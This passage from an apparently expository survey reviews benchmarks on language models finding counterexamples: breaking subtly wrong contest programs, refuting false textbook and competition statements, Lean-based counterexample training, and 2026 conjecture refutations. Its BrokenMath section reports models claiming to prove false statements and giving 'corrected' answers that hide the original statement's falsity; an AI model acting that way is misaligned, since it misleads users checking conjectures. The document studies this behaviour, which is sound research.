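The comparison between 9% and 48% is less direct than it looks. The researchers calculated the 48% from o3-mini's Codeforces rating of 2130 and did not have the model solve these problems. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a solver rated R solves a problem rated D with probability

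1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400)).

A solver rated 2130 would solve a problem of the same rating half the time, a problem rated 1730 about 91% of the time and a problem rated 2530 about 9% of the time. This is a reasonable way to predict results over many contests, but the model's results on these particular problems could differ.

A bigger concern is that the researchers selected incorrect programs that were hard to break, but did not select problems that were equally hard to solve. For each problem, they took the incorrect program that ranked highest on their measure of subtlety, then removed the 58 programs that random tests could break. If they had kept those programs and o3-mini had broken all of them, its score with no examples would have risen from 8.6% to about 22.5%. Choosing a typical incorrect program for each problem would probably have raised the score further.

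The results when the models saw a correct solution are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion, because they do not depend on ratings. Anyone with both programs can compare them line by line and look for an input on which they differ. Even so, o3-mini reached only 9.3%, and R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse than without the solution. Not knowing how to solve the problem therefore cannot have been the main obstacle for these models on these programs.

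The size of the gap also depends on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about equally bad at both tasks: it solved an estimated 6.6% of the problems and broke 4.6% of the programs. The two reasoning models with high contest ratings had the large gaps. Perhaps their training included far more practice at solving contest problems than at breaking programs. If so, different training could shrink the gap.

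For some wrong programs, finding an input that makes them fail is harder than solving the original problem. For example, many programs compare long strings by hashing, which replaces each string with a single number. Suppose a program reads strings of digits as numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 7. The strings "10" and "03" both give 3, so the program wrongly treats them as equal. A real program might divide by a number near a billion, so hardly any ordinary test would contain two different strings with the same remainder.

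*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to find such a pair. One is to generate many random strings and look for two with the same remainder. The number of strings needed is roughly the square root of the number of possible remainders, so a billion remainders would take tens of thousands of strings. The same arithmetic makes shared birthdays common in small groups. The other way is to construct the pair directly using lattice reduction, a technique from number theory. A contestant can solve the problem without hashing and without knowing either method.

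A program that crashes whenever the input has only one element is easy to break, however hard the problem is to solve. REFUTE supports the claim that the models of early 2025 were poor at breaking subtly wrong programs, but it cannot show that refuting is harder than solving in general.

### Tests with more typical mistakes

Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, collected a broader set of mistakes. Their benchmark, TestCase-Eval, has 500 Codeforces problems from 2024 with 200 wrong programs for each. Like Sinha and colleagues, they left out problems with several correct outputs. They also ran ten correct solutions to each problem and checked that their outputs agreed.

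The models had two tasks. In the "fault coverage" task, a model sees only the problem statement and writes up to 20 inputs, and its score is the share of wrong programs that fail on at least one of them. In the "fault exposure" task, a model sees one wrong program and may write one input to make it fail. Two human experts, with ratings of 2080 and 2237, did both tasks for 20 randomly chosen problems.

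| | One input, program not shown | Twenty inputs, program not shown | One input, program shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.9% | 82.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 80.0% | 36.5% |

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the best model at fault exposure, broke 43.8% of the programs, while the experts broke 93.3%. This gap is only a rough estimate because the experts' figure comes from two people and 20 problems, while the models attempted the whole benchmark.

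The experts scored only slightly higher than Qwen3-32B when neither saw the program, but their score rose from 56.2% to 93.3% when they could see it. Sixteen of the 19 models scored *lower* when they could see the program. The last column covers a sample of the wrong programs, which may be harder than the full set, so seeing the code did not necessarily hurt the models. But most of them apparently gained little or nothing from it. They could write good general tests but could not work out what was wrong with a particular program.

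With twenty attempts, that weakness hardly matters for typical mistakes, and Qwen3-32B came close to the experts without seeing any code. REFUTE is much harder partly because its filter removed the programs that fail under this kind of testing.

Yang and colleagues also sorted the wrong programs by how many official tests each had passed before failing. Qwen3-32B found failing inputs for 52.7% of the easy group and 33.2% of the hard group, while the experts stayed above 91% on both. The model succeeded on 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers, but only 21.2% of those that were too slow. Hort and Moonen (2025) point out in *Codehacks* that showing a program is too slow often requires an input about as large as the problem allows. It also requires knowing which large input triggers the worst case.

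Hort and Moonen's records of real hacks show that people also fail often. Codeforces users had made 1,002,339 hacking attempts by November 2024, of which 393,382 succeeded, or 39%, although the paper prints 42.1%. Their targets had already passed a set of tests, and many of the hackers were working against the clock. But they had also chosen their own targets and stood to lose points if they were wrong, which might help them do better than the experts in TestCase-Eval.

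People also make mistakes with the input rules. The input was invalid in 15.4% of the attempts, close to R1's rate of 14% on REFUTE.

Hort and Moonen published 288,617 of the successful hacks as a dataset, which they suggest using to train models to write breaking tests. Codeforces shortens long inputs in its public records, so they had to leave out 104,765 successful hacks, presumably including many that made a program run out of time. They could also match the hacks to the source code of only 2,196 programs, because the site's rules forbid automated collection of submissions. Most of the hacks therefore come without the program they broke, so a model can learn from them which inputs tend to cause trouble for a given problem, but not how to find the flaw in a given program.

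### When a few wrong programs survive

Two benchmarks share the name TCGBench. One comes from *Can LLMs Generate Reliable Test Case Generators?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studies whether models can write programs that generate test inputs for contest problems. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists this benchmark as having 208 problems with an average of five solutions each.

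The other TCGBench comes from *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) and has 1,840 problems with about 37 wrong programs each. The researchers asked three open models for 50 tests per problem. Many of the tests were wrong, and those that remained often caught less than 60% of the wrong programs. They caught every wrong program for fewer than 10% of the problems. Programs written by language models also passed the models' own tests more easily than the official tests. This suggests that a model's tests tend to miss the same cases as its programs.

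The researchers then combined the models' reasoning with human programming expertise in a method called SAGA. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* reports that SAGA's tests caught 90.62% of the wrong programs, but caught every wrong program for only 32.58% of the problems. With 37 wrong programs per problem, a miss rate of 9% leaves three or four undetected on average. REFUTE consists mostly of programs like these, so a model can catch most wrong programs in general and still score poorly on REFUTE.

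### Agents that run the program and try again

More recent systems let a model investigate the wrong program before choosing an input, and try again if the input doesn't make the program fail. In CodeHacker, which Shi and colleagues published in February 2026, a "code analyst" first looks for a weakness. To test whether a program mishandles disconnected graphs, for example, it can run the program on two isolated points and check whether it crashes. It can also calculate whether an intermediate value would exceed the largest number the program can store. Another component then creates a full-sized test that targets the suspected weakness, usually by writing a program that prints the test. Two other components generate extreme inputs and attack hash functions.

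The researchers tested several models on wrong programs that had passed a public dataset's tests. An attempt succeeded if the input was valid, the reference solution handled it correctly, and the wrong program gave a wrong answer, crashed, or exceeded the time or memory limit.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.83% | 23.76% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 51.40% | – |
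| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 38.37% | 20.06% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview | 35.65% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.64% | 10.00% |

These scores are not comparable with those on REFUTE. CodeHacker allows up to five rounds of refinement and counts slow programs and crashes, which REFUTE leaves out. Its target programs had passed a weaker set of tests, while Sinha and colleagues preferred programs that had passed every official test. The rise from 9% to 65% therefore does not measure progress between early 2025 and early 2026. The gap between the two columns is more informative, because the same model attacked the same programs with and without extended reasoning. All three models tested both ways did roughly twice as well or better with reasoning.

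Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that breaking programs is a reasoning task, but reasoning about the particular program seems to account for less of the success than one might expect. Removing the code analyst lowered GPT-5-Mini's score only from 51.40% to 49.86%. Removing the rounds of refinement lowered it more, to 46.60%. The attack on hash functions worked every time, but only about 0.4% of the programs were vulnerable to it.

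*Solvita* (2026), a system that writes contest programs, uses a similar agent called the "Hacker" to attack them. If the Hacker's first report of a flaw is weak, its instructions require it to run some code before submitting the report. Solvita then uses another prompt to generate a C++ program that prints exactly one test aimed at the reported flaw.

### Mistakes in the validator and the checker

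Automatic scoring is reliable only if the validator and the program that compares the outputs are correct, and Shi and colleagues found errors in both. They therefore had the model look for flaws in these two programs first. It tried to get invalid inputs past the validator and looked for unusual valid inputs that the validator would wrongly reject. For the claim about the greedy cashier, a coin set without a 1 would test whether the validator accepts invalid inputs, and a set whose only coin is a 1 would test whether it rejects valid ones.

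They did the same for the checker, the program that judges outputs when several are correct. Suppose the cashier has coins 1, 3 and 4 and must list the fewest coins that make 7. Both "3 4" and "4 3" are right, but a checker that compares text would reject one of them and report a counterexample to a correct program. To avoid introducing new errors, the researchers accepted a corrected answer only if the input was small, the steps were written out and a second model approved it. Human experts had to write or repair a validator or checker in less than 5% of cases.

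On problems with several correct outputs, correcting the validator slightly lowered the share of wrong programs that the existing tests caught, from 82.18% to 82.08%. Some wrong programs had failed only on invalid inputs, which don't count as counterexamples, and these programs passed once those inputs were removed.

With a better checker and the new breaking inputs, the share rose to 96.05%. Expert programmers inspected a random sample of 600 of these inputs and found that all were valid and broke their targets. Slightly more of the programs that the dataset had labelled correct also failed on the new inputs. Shi and colleagues think these programs are wrong and that earlier tests missed the errors. The inspection makes this plausible, but a remaining error in a validator or checker would have the same effect, so confirming it would require examining the individual cases.

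The breaking inputs also lowered the models' scores for *writing* programs. With one attempt per problem, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash went from slightly ahead of GPT-5-Mini to slightly behind it.

### Training a model to break programs

In *ATGen*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained small models specifically to write tests that break wrong programs. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes whatever earns a reward more likely. The task is harder than REFUTE's in that the model must also give the correct output for its input. The model earns one reward if the output is correct, another if the test also breaks the wrong program, and a third for the right format, all weighted equally.

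A fixed collection of wrong programs would soon become too easy, so the researchers kept adding harder ones. Whenever the model found a test that broke a program, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, write many solutions to the same problem. They looked for one that passed that test but failed the official ones, and replaced the broken program with it. They didn't ask GPT-4o-mini to plant subtle errors because they worried that the model would then learn to find artificial mistakes rather than natural ones.

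The best version, built on a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote a correct test that exposed the error in 36.99% of 911 wrong programs. The rate was 14.37% for the same model before training and 23.38% for GPT-4-turbo, a much larger but by then old model. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning on a fixed collection of programs, which reached 34.02%. Supplying harder programs added about three percentage points.

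The gain was also concentrated on easier mistakes. On the easiest third of the programs, the trained model scored 51.15% and GPT-4-turbo scored 26.73%. On the hardest third, the scores were 21.05% and 20.06%, so training brought the small model only level with an older, larger one on subtle errors. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the wrong programs in the test, and they may be easier to break than programs written by expert contestants.

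The requirement to predict the correct output matters a great deal. In the earlier example of the greedy cashier with coins 1, 3 and 4, a model that proposes the amount 6 has found a counterexample. But if it repeats the cashier's mistake and gives three as the fewest coins needed, instead of two, its test is wrong and earns no credit for breaking the program. Inputs that break programs are often unusual cases whose correct output is also hard to work out.

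The researchers measured this by varying the rewards. When they rewarded correct outputs and breaking inputs separately, 62.56% of the inputs broke the program, but only 44.67% of the tests had the right output. When they rewarded only tests that achieved both, the share of breaking inputs fell to 47.53% and the share of correct outputs rose to 67.72%. About 30% of the tests achieved both under either reward scheme.

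A judge with a reference solution can run it to get the correct output, so it does not need the model's prediction. For that judge, 62.56% is the relevant figure, and training the model to predict outputs as well makes it worse at finding inputs. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025), which compares methods for generating tests, describes a common substitute for a reference solution, a slow but simple program written by the model. Sinha and colleagues found that such programs are often wrong too.

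Breaking tests are also useful for choosing among candidate programs. Li, Dai and colleagues had a model write several solutions to each problem and kept the one that passed the most generated tests. With ten tests from their trained model, the chosen program was correct for 35.00% of the problems. Tests from UTGen, an earlier trained model, gave 30.67%, and tests written by people gave 38.33%.

### Invariants and specifications

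The same methods can refute a claimed invariant if somebody writes it into the program as a check. To test the claim that s is at most 2i, one would add a line at the top of the loop to stop the program with an error when s is greater than 2i. The input n = 6 triggers the error and refutes the claim. Since the program runs from its normal starting point, the judge also knows that the program can reach the failing state. A specification, which states what a program should return, can be written as a check on the final output in the same way.

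None of the benchmarks above scores invariants or specifications separately, and their results may not apply to either. Some false invariants should be easier to refute than a wrong program, because a check inside the loop can catch a violation that never affects the final output. But verification tools often use a solver to find a failing state, and the solver may return one that the program never reaches, such as i = −5, s = 0. A model working with such a tool has to find an input that leads to that state or show that none exists. An agent that attacks contest programs doesn't have this problem, because it always starts from an input.

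## Refuting textbook mathematical statements, in words and in Lean

In the experiments with contest programs, the models were told that each program was wrong. A mathematician usually doesn't know whether a new statement is true, and a user may ask a model to prove one that is false. The model then has to detect that the statement may be false before it can look for a counterexample.

### Deciding to refute

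In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured how often models notice that a statement they are asked to prove is false. They collected more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had GPT-5-mini turn them into plausible but false statements. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist compared each statement with the original problem and its solution, improved the wording, and discarded any that were meaningless or too easy to recognise as false. The researchers then asked ten models to prove the remaining 504.

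One of these statements is adapted from a problem in the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The problem concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, a non-zero constant term and no repeated roots, and a positive whole number k smaller than n. The assumption is that whenever a real polynomial aₖxᵏ + … + a₁x + a₀ divides P, at least one of the coefficients a₀, …, aₖ is zero. The original task is to prove that P has a non-real root, but in the altered version it is to prove that all of P's roots are real.

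The polynomial x² + 1 with k = 1 refutes the altered version. Its roots, i and −i, are both non-real, so no real polynomial a₁x + a₀ with a₁ ≠ 0 divides it. The only divisors covered by the condition are therefore constants, for which a₁ = 0, and all the conditions hold.

Some of the false statements cannot have a counterexample. A problem from another competition asks for all functions f, defined on the whole numbers from 10¹⁰⁰ upwards, that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y) for a fixed positive whole number c. The altered version claims that a non-zero solution exists. Showing that one function fails does not refute this claim, because another might work, so a refutation must prove that every non-zero function fails. Petrov and colleagues found that false claims of existence were common in their collection, so the benchmark tests the broader ability to reject a false premise, not just to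 find counterexamples.

GPT-5-mini sorted the answers into four groups by majority vote over three runs, and agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250 answers. An "ideal" answer disproves the altered statement and recovers the original theorem. A "corrected" answer recovers the original theorem without disproving the altered statement, and a "detected" answer recognises that the statement is false but doesn't recover the original. A "sycophantic" answer claims to prove the false statement.

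The table shows the share of sycophantic answers for five of the models. The last two columns cover only the 321 statements that came from proof problems, split by whether the model could solve the original problem.

| Model | All statements | Original solved | Original not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 33.3% | 56.4% |
| Grok 4 | 43.4% | 41.0% | 45.6% |
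| Qwen3-4B | 55.6% | 43.8% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 70.9% |

Most models accepted false statements more often when they could not solve the original problem. Failing to solve the problem may not cause the mistake, since errors in hard problems may also be harder to notice. Even when GPT-5 could prove the original, true statement, it claimed to prove the false version more than a fifth of the time.

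Telling the models to check the statement before trying to prove it helped, especially for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rate fell by 34.1 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from "corrected" answers, which solve a guessed version of the intended problem and may not mention that the original statement was false. A user checking a conjecture could easily misread such an answer as a proof of it. Training Qwen3-4B on good answers to false statements lowered its rate only from 55.6% to 51.0%.

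Choosing among several answers also helped less than it could have. The researchers had two Qwen models write four answers to each statement and pick the best. This lowered the rates by 5.4 and 8.6 points, but the models often picked a false proof when one of the other answers pointed out the problem.

A model may be more likely to accept a false conjecture if it invents its own conjectures. Petrov and colleagues asked models for a new theorem, secretly replaced the reply with a false statement from the benchmark, and then asked for a proof. The models accepted false statements more often under this setup, by up to 15.6 percentage points.

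The ICML 2026 version of *BrokenMath* still gives GPT-5's 29% as the best result. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) has newer figures from a similar test called BrokenArXiv, which uses 87 false statements based on the abstracts of research papers from February to April 2026. Some of the statements reverse an implication, and others restate a conjecture that the paper disproves. A model succeeds if it says the statement is false or says it cannot prove it. The next table compares the success rates with the same models' scores for written proofs on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

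| Model | BrokenArXiv | Olympiad proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.2% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 14.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect Olympiad proofs but still claimed to prove 62% of the false research statements, so skill at proving is evidently not enough for a model to reject false statements it is asked to prove. GPT-5.5 did much better, with a failure rate of 28%. GPT-5's rate was 29% on the competition statements, but research statements are probably harder to recognize as false, so the similar rates don't rule out progress between the two models.

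These scores don't measure how often the models found a counterexample, since a model could get credit just by admitting that it had no proof. The models had no tools for this test. A model that can run code might catch some false statements by trying small cases first.

### Examples in ordinary language

Undergraduate mathematics has books of counterexamples that show students why theorems need their hypotheses. CounterMath, a 2025 benchmark by Yinghui Li, Jiayi Kuang and others, takes 1,216 statements from four such textbooks. Models judge whether each statement is true, and the benchmark also evaluates the examples they use to justify their answers. Li and colleagues, who later translated the statements into Lean, reported that the models of the time had serious difficulty with the benchmark.

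A truth judgement is easy to score because it has only two possible answers. But a model can guess correctly, or reject a false statement for a bad reason. Examples are stronger evidence of understanding, but they are harder to score if the model writes them in ordinary language.

The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … refutes the statement that every bounded sequence converges. If a model writes only "take a sequence that oscillates between positive and negative values", its description also fits 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, …, which converges to 0. A generous grader will think of the first sequence and give the model credit for a counterexample it may not have found.

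A false statement often has infinitely many counterexamples, so a grader has to judge the mathematics of an answer and can't just compare it with the textbook's example. The textbook might refute "every continuous function is differentiable" with |x|, while the model could correctly use |x − 5| or a continuous function with no derivative at any point. When the grader is another language model, it can make the same mistakes as the model it is grading.

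### Objects that a program can check

A benchmark can avoid this problem by asking for an object in a fixed format and checking it with a program. MathConstruct (Mislav Balunović and others, 2025) does this for competition problems that ask for a construction. ComBench (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also grades the written proof, so readers can compare how well models argue that an object exists with how well they produce it.

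One of their problems, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a 2025 × 2025 grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. The tiles may differ in size but must not overlap.

The obvious approach leaves the squares on one diagonal uncovered and covers the rest of each row with strips. This takes 2n − 2 tiles on an n × n grid, because the first and last rows have one strip each and every other row has one on each side of the diagonal. The natural conjecture that no arrangement uses fewer tiles fails on a 4 × 4 grid, where the formula gives six tiles and the following arrangement uses five. Each letter marks a tile and each dot an uncovered square.

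```
A . B B
A E E .
. E E C
D D . C
```

Zhang and colleagues ask for an arrangement on a 25 × 25 grid in addition to the proof, because a reader can check every row and column of a grid that size by eye. A 2025 × 2025 grid is much too large for that. None of the ten models they tested solved this problem.

ComBench has 100 competition problems in combinatorics. All of them require a written solution, and half also require a mathematical object. A language model follows a marking guide to give each written solution 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. To check the objects, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write a Python checker for each problem that requires one. They tested each checker on an object known to be correct, and people inspected the checkers for missing conditions.

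If the object fails the check, a written solution that scored 6 or 7 points loses some of them, while one that scored 0 or 1 keeps its score. The researchers chose this rule after finding that highly rated proofs whose objects failed the check often had a hidden gap. Some asserted that a suitable object exists without constructing it, and others described the object too vaguely.

The table shows average percentages for the 50 problems that require an object. The models attempted each problem four times.

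| Model | Object accepted | Written proof | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0 | 72.3 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.0 | 68.9 | 64.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 75.0 | 66.3 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.5 | 56.1 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 40.5 | 24.9 | 22.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 15.0 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that proving and constructing are distinct abilities. Their main evidence is a comparison of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 with GPT-5.5. On problems that don't require constructing an object, Kimi-K2.6 averaged 43.5% and GPT-5.5 averaged 62.4%. On problems that do, Kimi-K2.6 scored higher, 83.7% to 77.7%, when only the best of four attempts counted.

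This comparison is weaker than it seems. The 83.7% score combines the proof with the object, so it doesn't measure construction alone. The two models produced acceptable objects equally often, and GPT-5.5 had the higher average combined score. With 50 problems, a six-point lead is about three problems. The large gap on the other half of the benchmark could also come from the choice of problems, since Kimi-K2.6 was only six points behind on written proofs when both models worked on the same 50 problems.

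The smaller models provide better evidence for a separation between constructing objects and writing proofs. Qwen3.6-35B produced an acceptable object in 40.5% of its attempts but scored only 24.9% on its proofs, while Gemma-4-31B-IT scored higher on proofs than on objects. A proof may also have to show that no better object exists, which can be much harder than producing the object. In the tile problem, a model could find a correct arrangement by trial and error without being able to explain why fewer tiles won't do.

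A checker can reject a correct counterexample because the model wrote it in the wrong format. Zhang and colleagues report that one model, SU-01, lost many points this way. A human reader would probably have accepted some of these answers, but might also have accepted some vague ones that a checker rightly rejects.

### Dropping a hypothesis from a theorem

A short Python program can check an arrangement of tiles, but many textbook counterexamples, such as |x|, need a proof. For these, Li and colleagues trained two small models, one to propose a counterexample in ordinary language and the other to write the proof in Lean.

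Training requires many false statements, but existing collections for Lean contain mostly true ones. Li and colleagues therefore took proved theorems and removed one hypothesis at a time. The following theorem about whole numbers shows how this works.

If p divides ab and p is prime, then p divides a or p divides b.

Dropping the hypothesis that p is prime leaves the claim that whenever p divides ab, it divides a or b. The first model might propose p = 6, a = 2 and b = 3. The second model then has to prove in Lean that a counterexample exists, and can use the proposed numbers to do so:

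```
example : ∃ p a b : ℕ, p ∣ a * b ∧ ¬ (p ∣ a ∨ p ∣ b) :=
  ⟨6, 2, 3, by decide, by decide⟩
```

The first line states that there are whole numbers p, a and b such that p divides ab but divides neither a nor b. The second line supplies the three numbers and has Lean check the two conditions by calculation. If the model had proposed p = 6, a = 2 and b = 6, the proof would fail, because 6 divides b.

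Some weakened statements are still true, so a model cannot find a counterexample to them. For example, if the original theorem also assumed that a is greater than 1, the statement would remain true without that hypothesis, because the theorem holds for every a.

### Why the object must violate the dropped hypothesis

A model that knows which hypothesis is missing also knows something about every possible counterexample. Write A(x) for the remaining hypotheses, B(x) for the dropped one and P(x) for the conclusion. The original theorem says that for every x,

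if A(x) and B(x), then P(x).

A counterexample to the new statement is an object x* for which A(x*) is true and P(x*) is false. B(x*) must also be false, because otherwise x* would meet all the hypotheses of the original theorem and P(x*) would be true. In the example, every counterexample has a p that isn't prime, so a model can't find one by trying p = 7.

An object can violate the dropped hypothesis without being a counterexample. For example, 1 isn't prime, but it divides every whole number, so p = 1 never refutes the claim.

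Li and colleagues use this fact to give a second reward during training. The models earn the main reward for a Lean proof that the object is a counterexample, and a smaller one for a Lean proof that it violates the dropped hypothesis. For p = 6, the second proof only has to show that 6 is not prime. When the main proof is too difficult, the models can still learn from the second reward to look among objects that violate the hypothesis. Evolutionary searches use scores for near misses in the same way, but someone has to invent a new score for each problem. The second reward shares a drawback with those scores, because the models can earn it with p = 1, which is also not prime.

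To test the second reward, the researchers trained the models with and without it, giving the main reward a weight of 0.8 with it and 1 without it. Removing hypotheses had produced 575,000 candidate problems, of which they set aside 3,000 for validation. The models worked through the rest once, in batches of 10,000. After each batch, Lean checked the proofs and the researchers updated both models, giving more weight to attempts with a higher reward.

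With both rewards, the models solved about 49% of the validation problems in one attempt (pass@1), compared with about 43% with only the main reward. With nine attempts, the figures were about 54% and 47%. Performance stopped improving about halfway through the training data, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that many of the problems were redundant. The validation set may include problems without a counterexample, in which case no model could reach 100%.

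### Results on textbook statements

The validation problems came from the same procedure as the training problems, so they show little about how the models perform on statements that people wrote. To test this, Li and colleagues had another language model translate CounterMath into Lean, which gave 1,058 formal problems. Some of the translations are wrong and may have no solution, so the researchers report the number of problems each model solved rather than a percentage.

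| Model | One attempt | Four attempts | Nine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' two models | 222 | 274 | 302 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 127 | 200 | 224 |
| Leanabell-Prover | 106 | 159 | 181 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 89 | 177 | 215 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61 | 135 | 158 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 | 66 | 82 |

The trained models solved 222 problems at the first attempt, 95 more than the best comparison model. The comparison models all date from 2025, so the table doesn't show how well current models would do. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are general models, and the other three specialise in Lean proofs. A general model could easily know a textbook counterexample but fail because it can't write a proof that Lean accepts.

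Most of the improvement seems to have come from better proofs. Li and colleagues also tested the same pair with neither model trained and with only one trained. On the textbook problems, the success rates with one attempt were as follows.

| | Proof writer before training | Proof writer after training |
|---|---|---|
| Object proposer before training | 14.1% | 19.1% |
| Object proposer after training | 15.2% | 20.9% |

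Training the proof writer added five or six percentage points, while training the proposer added one or two. Having another model suggest an object first helped even without training. The untrained pair solved about 149 problems, 22 more than its proof writer, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved alone.

Training the proposer had only a small effect, but finding textbook counterexamples may still be hard. The experiment doesn't cleanly separate finding a counterexample from proving that it works, because the proof writer can ignore the suggested object and use its own. Li and colleagues also report that the proposer, which has only 8 billion parameters, often made mistakes in simple calculations. A larger model or a calculator might help more than further training.

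A counterexample can also expose a mistake in a translation. If a theorem is known to be true and somebody refutes its Lean version, the Lean version must be a different statement. Li and colleagues' models refuted 174 of 3,000 Lean translations that they describe as unprovable at the first attempt, compared with 111 for the best earlier model. On another 3,000 problems, taken from steps in machine-written proofs, the figures were 213 and 144. A refuted step shows that the proof needs repair, as a local counterexample does in Lakatos's dialogue. But most of the problems in both sets were not refuted, so a failure to find a counterexample is weak evidence that a translation or a step is correct.

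### A printed example with the wrong conclusion

Li and colleagues illustrate their method with a theorem about a sequence of whole numbers, taken from the solution to a 2001 competition problem. From the fifth term onwards, the sequence follows the rule

x(n) = x(n − 1) − x(n − 2) + x(n − 3) − x(n − 4).

The theorem also assumes that x(10) = −267, x(11) = 211, x(12) = 375 and x(13) ≠ 420. It concludes that x(14) ≠ 523. The proof is one calculation:

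x(14) = x(13) − 375 + 211 + 267 = x(13) + 103.

So x(14) is 523 exactly when x(13) is 420, which the theorem rules out.

Dropping the hypothesis x(13) ≠ 420 makes the statement false. A counterexample must follow the rule, have the three given values, and have x(14) = 523. By the argument above, it must also have x(13) = 420. The sequence that starts 211, 375, 420, 523 meets these conditions. Its next six terms are 267, −211, −375, −420, −523 and −267, and then it repeats.

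The exercise printed in the paper asks for something else. Its last condition is x(14) ≠ 523, which is the conclusion of the original theorem, not its negation. The researchers mark as correct an answer that starts 211, 375, −103, 0 and has x(13) = −103 and x(14) = 0. This sequence satisfies every condition of the printed exercise, but it doesn't refute the weakened theorem, because x(14) is different from 523. The error is easiest to see from x(13), which isn't 420, so the sequence satisfies the hypothesis that a counterexample has to violate.

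This mistake may occur only in this example. If the program that generates the exercises made it elsewhere, some of the training and validation problems would require objects that refute nothing, and many of these objects would probably be easier to find than real counterexamples. Lean can't detect such a mistake because it checks only whether a proof establishes the given statement.

Even with the exercise as printed, none of the models' nine attempts was fully correct. In one attempt, the proposer solved the wrong equation and got a sequence of complex numbers, although the exercise requires whole numbers. In another, the proposer found the sequence starting 211, 375, −103, 0, but the proof writer used a different one, with the values −267, 211, 375 and 523 at positions 10 to 13 and zero everywhere else. That sequence breaks the rule at position 13, where the value should be 375 − 211 −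 267 − 0 = −103.

Li and colleagues say the second failure happened because the proof writer did not follow instructions. However, the prompt they print contains only the values x(10), x(11), x(12) and x(14), and leaves out the four starting terms that determine the sequence. The proof writer, like a person given the same four values, would have had to reconstruct the counterexample sequence before checking the claim.

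### Older tools that search without a language model

Programs could look for counterexamples to formal statements long before language models could write proofs. Nitpick, which Jasmin Blanchette and Tobias Nipkow described in 2010, works in Isabelle, another proof assistant. It looks for a counterexample among objects of a small fixed size by translating the problem into yes-or-no variables and passing it to a solver. If the solver finds nothing, Nitpick can try a larger size.

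Plausible, a tool for Lean, takes a simpler approach and tests the statement on random values. For the claim that p divides a or b whenever it divides ab, it tries random whole numbers until it finds a counterexample such as p = 6, a = 2 and b = 3. It then tries to find a smaller one. Both tools need little enough computation that people can run them before attempting a proof, and neither needs training data.

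Random testing has trouble when a finite calculation can't settle whether a proposed counterexample works. It can compare x(13) with 420, but it can't check that a sequence follows a rule at every position from 5 onwards. A language model can write a proof of this using the fact that the sequence repeats every ten terms.

Li and colleagues' table compares only language models, so it doesn't show how many of the 1,058 textbook problems Nitpick or Plausible could have refuted. That number would help to interpret the 222 problems that their models solved. Some of these may need only a few small numbers as a counterexample, which random testing could find in a few seconds without the two trained models.

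## Two famous conjectures refuted in 2026, and how each was checked

Open conjectures, unlike benchmark problems, don't come with answers, so somebody has to check a model's claimed refutation from scratch. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the unit distance conjecture, a claim about points in the plane. Specialists had to check this refutation because it is an infinite family of point sets with a proof from algebraic number theory. In July, a mathematician used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Anyone who knows some calculus can check that counterexample with pencil and paper.

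### What the Jacobian conjecture claims

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, computing each entry with a polynomial. For example, one such map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²). The map that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes it, so the first map has a polynomial inverse.

The Jacobian determinant is the determinant of the table of a map's partial derivatives. In this example, the rows are (1, 0) and (2x, 1), so the determinant is 1 everywhere. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map sends different points near it to different points. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, describes this as the claim that a map invertible near every point is invertible as a whole.

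A counterexample therefore has to be a polynomial map with a constant non-zero Jacobian determinant (H) and no polynomial inverse (the failure of P). Either condition is easy to meet alone. The map x² sends both 1 and −1 to 1, so it has no inverse, but its derivative 2x is not constant. The exponential function on the complex numbers has a derivative that is never zero and still sends both 0 and 2πi to 1, but it is not a polynomial. In one dimension the conjecture is true, since a polynomial with a constant non-zero derivative has the form ax + b, which has a polynomial inverse.

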